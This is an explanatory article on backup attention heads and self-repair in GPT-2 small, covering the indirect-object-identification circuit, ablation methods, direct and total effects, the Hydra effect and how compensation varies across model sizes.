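# Backup heads, self-repair and the problem of counting the components of GPT-2 small

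## Attention heads, circuits and the task that revealed the backups

Self-repair is the tendency of a trained neural network to partly compensate when a researcher disables one of its components. The best-known case is in GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Three of its attention heads, the components that move information from word to word, supply most of the answer in a simple grammatical task. When researchers disable these three heads, others, called backup heads, contribute more, and performance barely drops.

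This is a problem for mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how a network's parts produce its output. Researchers usually learn what a part does by disabling it and measuring how much worse the network performs. If another part compensates, the measurement understates the disabled part's contribution, and it is hard to say which parts belong to the mechanism or how much of the network researchers have explained.

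### GPT-2 small

OpenAI trained GPT-2 in four sizes on text from web pages. The models were trained to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The smallest has 12 layers and represents each token as a vector of 768 numbers, according to *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* by Radford, Wu and colleagues. That paper reports 117 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) for this model, while Hugging Face's model card, *GPT-2*, reports 124 million. For each of the 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary, the model computes a score called a logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability.

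The model keeps a running vector for each input token, called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the sum of the vector that first encodes the token and the output of every layer so far. In each of the 12 layers, 12 attention heads work in parallel, and each adds its output to the stream. A multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block of artificial neurons that processes each position separately, then adds its own output. After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into logits.

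Only the attention heads carry information from one position to another. At each position, a head computes a query and compares it with a key from that position and every earlier one. The comparison yields weights that add up to one, and the head copies a value from each position in proportion to its weight. A head "attends to" the word "Mary" when Mary's position gets a large share of the weight. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. Researchers label each head by layer and number, counting from zero, so 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9.

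Because the residual stream is a sum, researchers can measure a single head's contribution by how far its term raises or lowers the logit of "Mary". This measure is only approximate, since a normalisation step rescales the whole sum before the model computes the logits.

### A sentence with two names

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) set out to explain how GPT-2 small performs a task they call indirect object identification (IOI). After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary", the name that appears only once. They generated test sentences from 15 templates, filling in names from a list of 100 along with common places and objects.

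The main score is the logit difference, the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the wrong one. Anything that raises both logits equally cancels out, so the score isolates the choice between the two names. Across 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small's logit difference averaged 3.56, and the model ranked the correct name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The ratio of two tokens' probabilities is the exponential of their logit difference, so a difference of 3.56 makes the correct name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The correct name's probability averaged only 49%, because the model also assigns probability to other words.

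### Circuits and ablations

The model can be drawn as a graph, with a node for every component and an edge wherever one component's output feeds into another. Wang and colleagues define a circuit as a part of that graph responsible for some behaviour, here the IOI task. *Zoom In* gives an older and finer definition, in which a circuit is made of features, which are directions in a layer's activations, and the weights between them. The coarser definition makes counting easier, because the model has exactly 144 heads and nobody disputes the boundaries between them.

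Researchers test a proposed circuit by ablating everything outside it, which means replacing each outside component's output with a value that lacks the relevant information. The choice of value matters a good deal.

Zero ablation replaces a component's output with zeros. This is the simplest option, but zero has no special meaning inside the model. Later components may depend on an earlier one's average output as if it were a constant, and Wang and colleagues got noisy results when they removed that constant. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) still uses zero ablation for its main experiments and repeats them with mean ablation as a check.

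Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average over a reference set of inputs. Wang and colleagues built their reference set from the same templates with three unrelated names, so that no name repeats and no answer stands out, and they averaged within each template to keep the grammar intact. Resample ablation replaces the output with the component's output on one other input. The network really generates every value inserted this way, which is why *The Hydra Effect* (2023) rates the method as probably the most principled option.

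*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that mean and resample ablation delete only the information that varies across the reference inputs and preserve whatever is constant. If a head's output encodes both "a name goes here" and "the name is Mary", only the second part disappears. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda's *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), swapping activations between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" reveals components that depend on which leader the sentence names, but misses any that register only that the answer should be a country.

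Ablating a head changes everything downstream of it, so the result mixes the head's own effect with its effect through later heads. Wang and colleagues devised path patching to separate the two. They replace a head's output with its value from a different sentence, but let the change travel only along a chosen route, either to the logits or to one later head. They freeze every other head along the way at its original output.

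### The 26 heads

A person could solve the IOI task by finding all the names in the sentence, striking out any that occurs twice, and answering with the one that remains. Wang and colleagues concluded that GPT-2 small does roughly this, using 26 heads in seven classes.

| Class | Number | Heads | What they do in the example sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2 | 2.2, 4.11 | Record at "went" that the word before it was "John" |
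| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Attend from the second "John" to the first and signal the repeat |
| Induction heads | 4 | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Detect the same repeat by attending from the second "John" to "went" |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Steer the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name movers | 3 | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend from the final "to" to "Mary" and raise its logit |
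| Negative name movers | 2 | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to names in the same way but lower their logits |
| Backup name movers | 8 | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Contribute more when the name movers are absent |

Wang and colleagues found these heads by working backwards from the output. They used path patching to test each head's route to the logits. Replacing 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 caused a large drop in the logit difference, while replacing 10.7 or 11.10 caused a large rise. The first three put an average of 0.59 of their attention on the correct name. To check that these three copy names in general, Wang and colleagues fed name vectors through each head's weights and ranked the output tokens. The input name was among the top five more than 95% of the time, against less than 20% for an average head. It is less clear why a model should have heads that push the right answer down,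 but Wang and colleagues speculate that they work as a hedge against confident mistakes.

Path patching into the name movers' queries showed that four S-inhibition heads ("S" for the subject, John) direct them to "Mary". These heads attend from the final word to the second "John" and pass on two signals, one for the position of the first "John" and one for the name itself. Wang and colleagues measured each signal's effect by replacing the heads' outputs with those from altered sentences. The logit difference was close to 2.31 × *position* + 0.99 × *name*, so position counts for more than twice as much as the name. Each variable is 1 when its signal is correct and −1 when it is inverted, and *name* is 0 when an unrelated name takes John's place. With both signals inverted, the logit difference fell to −3.16, so the model favoured "John" nearly as strongly as it had favoured "Mary".

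The duplicate-token and induction heads feed the S-inhibition heads. Three of them, 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9, have diffuse attention patterns, and Wang and colleagues label them "fuzzy" members of their classes. The researchers found the backup heads last, when they removed all three name movers and the logit difference fell by only 5%.

If the model works by detecting repeated names, an extra mention of Mary should cause errors. With a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" inserted in the middle, the model ranked the wrong name first 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the extra mention was of John. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit, so the result supports the three-step account more than it supports the list of 26 heads.

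The list also omits the MLP layers, all of which Wang and colleagues kept running throughout. Knocking out any single MLP after the first did little harm, but knocking out all of these together reduced the logit difference to −1.1. A group of components can be necessary even when each one can be removed with little effect, and the same problem arises with the heads.

### Why anyone counts

A complete account of a network would be something like a catalogue, with a list of parts and a rule for deciding when a part counts as explained. Researchers need the list to know what remains to be done, and without the rule two of them can report different progress from the same results. The catalogue matters most for negative claims, because showing that a network contains no mechanism of some unwanted kind requires examining all of it.

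GPT-2 small is the natural place to try because it is small and heavily studied, and researchers are still mapping it. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) tests 28,512 possible connections among the 144 heads and keeps 1,051. It groups two of the three name movers with the model's induction heads in a community of 30 heads.

The fraction of the model that the IOI circuit uses depends on the unit counted. The circuit includes 26 of 144 heads, or 18%. Wang and colleagues report 1.1% because they count each head separately at every token position, and each of the 26 is used at only one. Identifying a head's role in one task also explains only part of what it does if it has several roles. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs* (2024) reviewed every head in GPT-2 small and estimated that at least 90% have multiple unrelated roles.

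Backup heads make a mechanism's components hard to count, whatever unit is chosen. Suppose head A writes the answer, and head B contributes nothing while A is in place but supplies the answer once A is removed. Explaining what the network does on an ordinary sentence requires only A, so the count is one. Switching the behaviour off requires removing both heads, and a circuit without B gives the wrong prediction about what happens when A is removed, so for these purposes the count is two. The most common search procedure ablates heads one at a time and keeps those whose removal hurts performance. If B compensates fully, removing either head alone changes nothing, so the count is zero.

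Heimersheim and Nanda liken this to an OR gate, where either input is enough to turn the output on, and they acknowledge that it fits poorly with attempts to define a circuit. Compensation in real models is usually partial, so A tends to remain visible. B is harder to find. In *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), ablating single heads in the intact model barely separates the eight documented backups from the other heads. Whether B contributes nothing before A is ablated is also disputed, since *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) traces apparent repair to couplings between heads already present in the undisturbed model. Counting the backups raises the size of the IOI circuit from 18 heads to 26.

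## The backup name-mover heads and how eight of them were chosen

Most classes in the IOI circuit contain several heads that do much the same job, so Wang and colleagues wondered whether they had missed any. To check, they knocked out all three name movers (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) at once. The logit difference dropped by only 5%, much less than expected given that these heads had the largest positive effects on the answer.

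The knockout was a mean ablation, so the name movers' output could still indicate that a name comes next, but not which name. A 5% drop takes the logit difference from 3.56 to about 3.38, which reduces "Mary" from roughly 35 times as probable as "John" to roughly 29 times.

### What changed in the damaged model

To see which heads had taken over, Wang and colleagues repeated path patching with the name movers knocked out, again testing each head's direct path to the logits. Each head then had two scores, one with the name movers intact and one with them knocked out.

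Heads that had helped only slightly in the intact model were now the main contributors. The two negative name movers, 10.7 and 11.10, also did less harm than before, and the effect of 10.7 became positive. Head 10.7 performs copy suppression: it makes whatever word the model is already about to predict less likely. Without the name movers, it has less to suppress. That would explain why its negative effect weakened, but not obviously why it became positive.

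The model recovered partly because some heads helped more and partly because others hurt less. A head that stops subtracting 0.5 from the logit difference raises it as much as a head that starts adding 0.5. Wang and colleagues nevertheless used the name "backup" only for heads that helped more.

### The 2% rule

The heads with a positive effect after the knockout included some S-inhibition heads, which mainly steer the name movers' attention. Wang and colleagues left these in their own class and chose as backup name movers the eight heads that belonged to no other class and had an effect above 2%. This is presumably 2% of the original logit difference, or about 0.07. They call the choice arbitrary and give no reason for the 2% threshold.

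The rule therefore depends partly on the order in which the researchers identified the heads. Had they discovered the backups before the S-inhibition heads, some heads might have ended up with the other label. So might 10.7, which had a positive effect after the knockout but was already labelled a negative name mover. The eight backups are the previously unlabelled heads above a threshold, and the number of heads that compensate is probably larger. A different threshold would also have changed the size of the whole circuit.

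In the main text of the same paper, Wang and colleagues describe the rule slightly differently, saying they selected the eight heads with the highest direct influence after the knockout. Taken literally, this would include any S-inhibition head that ranked high enough. The appendix version is more specific and is probably closer to what they did.

They add that the exact choice of backups makes no significant difference to how the circuit behaves, and that these heads matter least individually. This is reassuring for anyone who wants a circuit that performs the task. But if several lists of backups work about equally well, someone counting the circuit's parts cannot use its performance to determine which list is right.

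Even the total number of heads differs between versions of the paper. The preprint reports 26 and lists them all in an appendix. Wang and colleagues' abstracts for a 2022 NeurIPS workshop and for ICLR 2023 both report 28, also in seven classes. Neither abstract names the heads, so the two that make up the difference can't be identified from them. Later work generally follows the preprint's list, including its eight backups.

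### What the eight heads do

Wang and colleagues examined the eight backup heads in the intact model, before any knockout. They looked at where each head attends and which name it favours, and found that only four closely resemble name movers.

| Head | Behaviour in the intact model | Fall in logit difference when removed |
|---|---|---|
| 9.0 | Resembles a name mover: attends to "Mary" and raises its logit | 0.04 |
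| 10.1 | Resembles a name mover | 0.12 |
| 10.6 | Resembles a name mover | 0.23 |
| 10.10 | Resembles a name mover | 0.23 |
| 10.2 | Attends equally to "Mary" and the first "John" and raises both | 0.16 |
| 11.9 | Attends equally to "Mary" and the first "John" and raises both | 0.04 |
| 11.2 | Attends more to the first "John" and favours "John" | 0.42 |
| 9.7 | Attends to the second "John" and writes negatively | 0.14 |

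The last column comes from a separate test, in which Wang and colleagues ran the circuit alone, with all heads outside it ablated. They removed the name movers and then the backups one at a time, in the order 10.10, 10.6, 10.2, 10.1, 11.2 and 9.7. For 9.0 and 11.9 they also removed the negative name movers. The figures are not strictly comparable, because a different amount of the circuit had already been removed when each head was tested. Still, the figures for 9.0 and 11.9 are only about 1% of the full model's logit difference, although both heads had passed the 2% threshold in the path-patching test.

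Head 11.2 is the strangest of the eight because it pushes the intact model's output towards "John", the wrong answer, yet removing it causes the largest fall in the column. Its behaviour must change a good deal once the name movers and several other backups are missing. Wang and colleagues did not investigate how, and they say these heads need more precise descriptions.

The paper's two accounts of head 9.7 also conflict. The main text describes a head that seems to track the subjects of clauses and copies the second "John". In the appendix, the head attends to the same word but lowers the logit of "John". Only the appendix's description fits a backup, because lowering "John" would widen the logit difference between the two names, and removing 9.7 does reduce that difference. Copying "John" would have the opposite effect.

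Removing the three name movers from the isolated circuit lowered the logit difference from 2.62 to 2.11, a fall of 19%. This loss is larger than in the full model, possibly because heads outside the 26 help to compensate there but could not do so in the isolated circuit. The comparison is shaky because the main text implies a starting value of 3.10 for the circuit, not 2.62.

### The hand-off, measured again in 2026

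*Conditional Co-Ablation* measures the same event in more detail. Gong and colleagues set the outputs of the three name movers to zero and summed each head group's direct contributions to the logit difference before and after. They averaged the results over four sets of 96 sentences. The row for everything else in the table below follows by subtraction.

| Source of the logit difference | Intact model | Name movers removed | Change |
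|---|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | +2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| 8 backup heads | +0.57 | +1.68 | +1.11 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | +0.39 | +1.16 |
| Everything else (mainly MLPs) | +0.26 | +0.22 | −0.04 |
| **Total** | **2.57** | **2.29** | **−0.28** |

The name movers' direct contribution is nearly as large as the model's entire logit difference, but knocking them out lowers that difference by only 0.28. The backups as a group already add 0.57 in the intact model, and they roughly triple that contribution after the knockout.

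The third row covers the 133 heads on neither list, which went from opposing the correct answer to supporting it. Their combined change was slightly larger than that of the eight documented backups, so those backups account for only about half of the compensation by attention heads. The 133 include the negative name movers, so some of the change probably comes from these heads opposing the correct answer less, as Wang and colleagues saw in 2022. They also include the S-inhibition heads and every head that fell below the 2% threshold. Gong and colleagues do not break the group down further, so it is unclear how many heads share the change.

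In the intact model, head 10.6 places 0.29 of its attention on "Mary" but contributes only 0.07 to the logit difference. Once the name movers are missing, it contributes 0.21. When Gong and colleagues removed the name movers one at a time, the average damage from ablating one of the eight backups rose gradually, from 0.05 with no name movers missing to 0.06, 0.08 and finally 0.10. For randomly chosen heads, it stayed near 0.01 or 0.02 throughout.

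To test whether the model depends on the backups' larger contributions after the knockout, Gong and colleagues kept the name movers at zero and froze the eight backups at their outputs from the intact model. Each backup kept its ordinary contribution but could not increase it. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57, from 2.29 to about 1.72.

This is good evidence that the backups' response matters, but the random control is too noisy for a strict comparison. Freezing eight random heads caused an average drop of 0.27, with a standard deviation of 0.37 across the four sets of sentences. Also, 0.57 is only half of the 1.11 that the backups appeared to add. A likely reason is that later heads could still respond. If a head in layer 9 is frozen, heads in layers 10 and 11 can make up for some of the loss, just as the backups did for the name movers.

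The list of eight also omits some heads that matter in this way. Gong and colleagues used their own method to find heads whose importance grows after the knockout, and only four of their top eight were on the 2022 list. Freezing their top eight caused a drop of 0.90, more than freezing the documented backups did.

They also compared what happens when the two groups disappear separately and together:

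| Heads removed | Sum of the losses from removing each head alone | Loss from removing them together |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backup heads | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

By this measure, the eight backups matter as much to the intact model as the three name movers do, since removing either group lowers the logit difference by about 0.3. Removing both lowers it by 1.30, nearly twice the sum of the separate reductions. The remaining logit difference is about 1.27, half of the original, so the model still gives "Mary" a higher logit than the other name after losing all eleven heads that researchers had identified as moving her name to the output.

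### Why the loss was 5% in 2022 and 11% in 2026

A fall from 2.57 to 2.29 is a loss of 11%, about twice what Wang and colleagues reported. Gong and colleagues do not discuss the discrepancy, but differences between the two groups' methods could explain it.

Part of the gap comes from the different baselines. The model's logit difference was 3.56 on the sentences from 2022 and only 2.57 on those from 2026, so the same absolute loss is a larger percentage of the 2026 baseline. A loss of 0.28 would be 8% of the 2022 baseline, which accounts for about half of the gap. The baselines probably differ because Wang and colleagues used 15 templates with the two names in either order, while Gong and colleagues used a single template in which the correct name always comes first.

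The type of ablation is the most obvious possible cause of the remaining difference, which is between absolute losses of about 0.18 and 0.28. Wang and colleagues replaced the name movers' outputs with averages, while Gong and colleagues used zeros. Using zeros also removes the constant part of a head's output, which could disturb later components that rely on it. There is also some ordinary variation between experiments. In another experiment in the same paper, Gong and colleagues shrank the name movers' outputs to zero in steps, and the logit difference fell from 2.58 to 2.36, or 9%.

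A third group found no loss. In *MURANO*, a paper that introduces software for interpretability experiments, Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues (2026) repeated parts of the IOI study. Using path patching, they found that the strongest positive heads were the same three name movers and the strongest negative heads were the same two negative name movers. But when they mean-ablated the three name movers together, the logit difference rose slightly, from 3.484 to 3.520. They point out that this result does not show the heads to be necessary for the answer. Someone who ran only this test might reasonably have left all three out of the circuit.

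Mean ablation produced a 5% loss and a 1% gain, both milder than the results with zero ablation. That fits the explanation above, although a handful of experiments on different sentences cannot confirm it. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad and colleagues offer a more general reason to expect such differences. They treat every ablation as a change in the strength of a head's signal, and the size of that change depends on the replacement value and the sentence. Seven of the ten IOI heads that their intervention could reach responded in proportion to the strength of the name movers' signal.

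## Measuring self-repair: direct effect, total effect and the Hydra effect

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, the three name movers add 2.52 to GPT-2 small's logit difference (their direct effect), but removing them lowers it by only 0.28 (their total effect). Self-repair accounts for the gap of 2.24, or 89% of the direct effect.

### Direct, total and compensatory effects

The definitions come from causal inference, and McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues at Google DeepMind applied them to this problem in *The Hydra Effect* (2023). Total and direct effects both compare the model's score after an ablation with its original score. They differ in whether the rest of the network may respond:

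*Total effect* = score when later components respond to the ablation − original score

*Direct effect* = score when every other component keeps its original output − original score

The direct and total effects are both negative for a component that helps, so strictly the name movers have a direct effect of −2.52 and a total effect of −0.28. Researchers often drop the minus sign and use "direct effect" for the amount a component adds in the intact model.

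A third quantity adds up the responses of the later components:

*Compensatory effect* = sum, over all later components, of (contribution after the ablation − contribution before it)

Leaving normalisation aside, the total change in the score is the lost contribution plus the compensatory effect. For the name movers, that is −2.52 + 2.24 = −0.28.

A component's direct effect can be measured without an ablation, by applying the model's last step to that component's output alone. McGrath and colleagues treat σ, the number by which the final normalisation divides the residual stream, as a constant. A layer with output *a* then contributes (*a*/σ) × *G* × *W* to the logits, where *G* is a set of learned scaling weights and *W* is the matrix that turns vectors into logits. The contributions of all the layers add up to the model's actual logits. A single run gives the direct effect of every component,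 whereas each total effect needs a separate run.

A component can have a direct effect only at the position where the model makes its prediction. In the IOI circuit, the duplicate-token heads write at the second "John", but the model predicts the next word at the final "to". Their direct effect on the answer is therefore zero, even though the S-inhibition heads depend on them. Only the total effect includes this indirect contribution.

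### Why ablation should show more and often shows less

McGrath and colleagues found that, for most prompts and most layers of their model, a layer's direct effect was larger than its total effect, which is the loss from ablating it. They had expected the total effect to be at least as large, because ablating a component removes whatever it adds to the answer and may also disrupt later components that use its output. The two measures were also poorly correlated, except in the late layers.

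The expectation assumes that later components build on what earlier ones write. If a later component opposes an earlier one, or can do the same job, removing the earlier one costs less than it contributed. McGrath and colleagues illustrate both possibilities with toy functions. An input *u* sets the value of a component *x*, so normally *x* = *u*. The output *y* is the sum of *x* and the response of a later component, *f*:

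*y* = *x* + *f*(*x*, *u*)

Ablation sets *x* to 0. Two choices of *f* leave the output unchanged:

| Type | Later component's response | Output before ablation | Output after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | *f* = −*x* | 0 | 0 |
| Self-repair | *f* = 0 if *x* = *u*, otherwise *f* = *u* | *u* | *u* |

In both cases *x* has a direct effect of *u* and a total effect of zero. Under erasure, the later component cancels *x* whatever value *x* has, so *x* never influences the output. Under self-repair, *x* produces the entire output until the ablation, when the later component takes over. Someone who looked only at the change caused by the ablation could not tell the two apart.

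The self-repair function is deliberately crude. If an intervention only halved *x*, the later component would still supply all of *u*, and the output would rise to 1.5*u*. Real components are unlikely to behave so abruptly.

Something like partial erasure also happens in undisturbed models. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote. The reversal is stronger when the previous layer's output is stronger, so removing a layer also removes some of the opposition to it. But GPT-2 was one of the two families without this pattern. In GPT-2 small, the known opposition comes from particular components, such as head 10.7.

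This kind of offsetting may be uncommon among individual components. *AtP* (2024), which presents a fast approximation to ablation, reports the ratio of direct to total effect as a sign of cancellation. The median ratio was 0.77 among components with any direct effect, so a typical component mattered somewhat more under ablation than its direct effect suggested. Two of the most serious cases that the basic approximation missed had ratios of 5.35 and 12.2. In the second case, the effect measured by ablation would be only about a twelfth of the direct effect.

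### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues studied a 32-layer language model with 7 billion parameters, built to the design of DeepMind's Chinchilla models. They used 1,209 prompts from Counterfact, a collection of factual statements, and cut each statement off just before the answer. For example, the model should complete "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of" with "baseball". The score was the logit of the model's top-ranked token minus the average logit across the vocabulary.

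*The Hydra Effect* describes experiments that ablated whole layers rather than single heads. For each prompt, the researchers first recorded how much each attention and MLP layer contributed to the score. They then replaced one layer's output at the last position with its output on a different prompt, ran the rest of the model again and recorded all the contributions a second time. Information flows only forward through the layers, so any change in a later layer had to be a response to the ablation. They repeated this with 15 replacement prompts because the results varied a lot between replacements.

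In the example prompts McGrath and colleagues studied, ablating one attention layer made another, layer 20, contribute much more. The other attention layers hardly changed, while several MLP layers that had been suppressing the answer now suppressed it less. They named the increase in attention layers' contributions the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads in place of severed ones. They admit in a footnote that the comparison is loose, since sometimes only one head grows in importance and the model still performs worse than before.

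To see how general this was, they ablated every layer on every prompt. For each layer, they plotted its direct effect against the compensatory effect that followed and fitted a straight line. The variance explained measures how closely the compensation tracks the size of the lost contribution, and it peaked at 92% in layer 23. The slope measures how much of the contribution comes back. It was below one in every layer after layer 13, and in the middle layers the later changes restored about 70% of the lost score. Removing a layer that had contributed 1 logit would therefore lower the score by about 0.3 logits. Compensation can be very predictable and still small, so the 92% does not mean that the model recovered 92% of the lost score.

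When layer 23 was ablated, almost all of the response came from MLP layers that suppressed the answer less. Attention layers contributed more when the ablated layer was earlier in the network. So although the study's most striking figure is good evidence for compensation, it is poor evidence for backup heads.

The relationship did not hold in the early layers or the last ones. Early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect, so later layers had little to restore. The last layers had few or no layers after them that could compensate.

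These results showed that compensation can occur in a model other than GPT-2 small, on text other than sentences about two people, and without dropout, a training technique that DeepMind had not used for this model. But they covered only one model and one narrow kind of text. Ablating an entire layer is also a drastic intervention, and the model might respond differently to the loss of a single head.

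### Single heads on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested this with individual heads and ordinary text. They measured self-repair as follows:

*Self-repair* = change in the correct token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

In their example, a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct next token. When they replace the head's output with its output on unrelated text, its direct effect falls to about zero, a change of −0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, which means that changes in later components have made up for 60% of the head's direct effect.

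The equation starts from the actual change in the logit, so it captures every later response, including any change in the final normalisation. The possible outcomes for a head with a direct effect of 0.5 include:

| Change in the logit | Self-repair | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| −0.7 | −0.2 | Breakage: later components also do worse |
| −0.5 | 0 | No net compensation |
| −0.2 | 0.3 | Partial repair |
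| 0 | 0.5 | Complete repair |
| +0.1 | 0.6 | Overcorrection: the model does better without the head |

For a head that lowers the correct logit, such as a negative name mover, the signs reverse and the measured repair is negative.

A positive self-repair value doesn't show that another component has taken over the head's job. Rushing and Nanda imagine a component that adds *x* to a logit and a later one that responds by subtracting 0.7*x*. Together they add 0.3*x*. If ablating the first component also stops the subtraction, the logit falls by only 0.3*x*, and the equation gives a self-repair of 0.7*x*, or 70%, although the later component never added anything to the logit.

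Rushing and Nanda ran the test on GPT-2 small, medium and large, three models of up to about 1 billion parameters from the Pythia family, and Meta's Llama-7B. For the Pythia models and the two smaller GPT-2 models, they used 1 million tokens from the Pile, the collection of text Pythia was trained on. They used less text for GPT-2 large and Llama-7B.

Most heads have little direct effect on most tokens, so an average over all the text would be mostly noise. Rushing and Nanda therefore kept only the 2% of tokens on which each head's direct effect was highest, or 20,000 per head out of a million. The results describe heads on the tokens where they contribute most, which may not be typical. Other components probably also predict the right word on those tokens, and Rushing and Nanda expect this to increase the part of self-repair that comes from normalisation.

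Many heads in the later layers of these models, including GPT-2 small, showed self-repair, though the amount varied by head. In early layers, the plotted averages fell in a region that Rushing and Nanda label "breakage". This fits the original expectation about ablation, since later components are more likely to depend on what an early head writes.

### Imperfect and noisy

Rushing and Nanda call self-repair "imperfect" because it usually restores only part of a head's direct effect. Ablating a head still causes a small but noticeable loss when averaged over many tokens. This agrees with the 70% figure for the Chinchilla model, where the loss was also smaller than the direct effect but not zero.

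"Noisy" means that the amount of repair varies, even for one head. Rushing and Nanda examined four hand-picked heads in Pythia-410M on 5,000 tokens each. Heads 22.11 and 20.6 showed repair on average, but the amount varied widely from token to token. On some tokens self-repair is negligible, and on others it exceeds the head's direct effect, so that removing a helpful head improves the prediction. An average of 60% could mean that the model recovers 60% of the head's direct effect every time, or that it alternates between no repair and overcorrection.

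The other two heads, 23.1 and 20.14, showed no clear relationship between the direct effect and the loss from ablation. This is surprising for 20.14, which often has a substantial direct effect. Rushing and Nanda suggest that later components may compensate almost completely for its ablation. Since they chose the four heads by hand, the examples show that such variation exists but not how common it is.

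They had expected cleaner results from single heads than from whole layers, but did not get them. The difference in text probably explains part of the contrast with the 92% at layer 23, since the Counterfact prompts are all similar requests for a fact, while the Pile contains many kinds of text. Some of the noise may also come from the uneven strength of ablations described in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*.

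### Why an ablation score has no fixed correction

Rushing and Nanda give an example of a simple hypothesis that their data immediately rule out: later components restore 70% of the direct effect of every late head. If this were true, self-repair would be a minor nuisance, because researchers could divide the observed loss by 0.3 to recover a head's contribution.

Correcting a total effect for an assumed rate of self-repair can fail badly. For the name movers in GPT-2 small, assuming 70% repair means dividing their total effect of 0.28 by 0.3. This gives 0.93, little more than a third of their measured direct effect of 2.52. Getting the right answer would require assuming 89% repair, and nobody could know that figure without first measuring the direct effect. If repair is complete, the total effect is zero and no multiplier can recover the direct effect. If the model overcorrects, the estimate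 has the wrong sign.

An average percentage is also hard to calculate, because a head's direct effect is often close to zero and dividing by such a small number produces enormous values. If a head contributes 0.01 and later components change by 0.1, repair is 1,000%. When Rushing and Nanda needed a percentage for one source of repair, they kept only the top 2% of tokens and capped each value between 0 and 100%. Capping can distort the average. If repair is 300% on one token and −150% on two others, the true average is zero but the capped average is 33%. Rushing and Nanda treat their percentages as a sign that an effect exists, not as precise estimates.

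Researchers can measure a head's direct effect, but this captures little of what a head does when it works through other heads. For those heads, the ablation score is the main evidence. Rushing and Nanda measured only the repair of direct effects, so their results can't be used to correct these ablation scores.

More recent work makes a universal factor look even less likely. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) studied the IOI task in larger models and measured how much each source contributed to the repair. When they zeroed the outputs of ten name-retrieving heads in GPT-2 XL, the rest of the model made up for 0.97 logits. Other heads and MLP layers supplied 0.51 logits, copy-suppression heads supplied 0.32 by subtracting less, and normalisation supplied the remaining 0.14.

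Gupta and colleagues then compared six Pythia models, all trained on the same text in the same order. Heads contribute different amounts in different models, so they adjusted the damage until each model had lost about 0.8 logits of direct contribution, rather than removing the same number of heads from each. They measured the result on 2,000 new sentences. The last column below is calculated from their figures.

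| Model | Direct contribution lost | Fall in logit difference | Share repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 108% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | 128% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 104% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 46% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 32% |
| Pythia-12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 32% |

A negative fall means the logit difference rose. The three smaller models overcorrected on average, while the two largest recovered only about a third of the loss. Because recovery varied this much across six models performing the same task, a correction factor taken from one could be badly wrong for another.

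The larger models could have backups despite showing little repair. In Pythia-12B, the attention heads outside the ablated and copy-suppression groups together added back only 0.07 logits. But when Gupta and colleagues prevented the main responding heads from adjusting, the fall in the logit difference grew from 0.58 to 0.88. Some heads may have offset the damage while others added to it, partly cancelling the repair, although Gupta and colleagues have not tested this. It took 34 heads to account for 90% of the positive response in this model, compared with one in Pythia-1B. The amount of repair is therefore a poor guide to how many heads take part.

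It isn't clear that repair generally declines as models grow. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, ablating the five strongest induction heads destroyed between 3.6% and 63.7% of a model's ability to continue repeated text, depending on the model. The loss was 4.7% in GPT-2 medium and 3.6% in GPT-2 large, which suggests more compensation in larger models. This result is hard to compare with the evidence of a decline because the experiment did not match the amount of damage across models. A large model may also have many other induction heads that were already doing the same work, so it could lose five without any other head changing.

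Even in GPT-2 small, the amount of repair depends on training. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) applied Rushing and Nanda's equation to name mover 9.9 while training the model further on IOI sentences. Self-repair rose steadily at first and then shifted abruptly. Part of the rise may reflect a larger contribution from the head, since the extra training also strengthened the original circuit. The equation measures repair in logits, not as a share of the head's contribution, so it doesn't correct for this.

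## What causes the compensation

Some compensation comes from components that take on no new role. A later head may stop opposing a signal once the signal is gone, or the final normalisation may enlarge whatever remains in the residual stream. In other cases, a different head starts supplying the answer. Anyone counting a circuit's components needs to know which of these happened, because only a head that starts supplying the answer is an obvious addition to the count.

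For the IOI task, Gupta and colleagues split the result of an ablation into four terms:

*Fall in logit difference* = *D* − *R* − *B* − *N*

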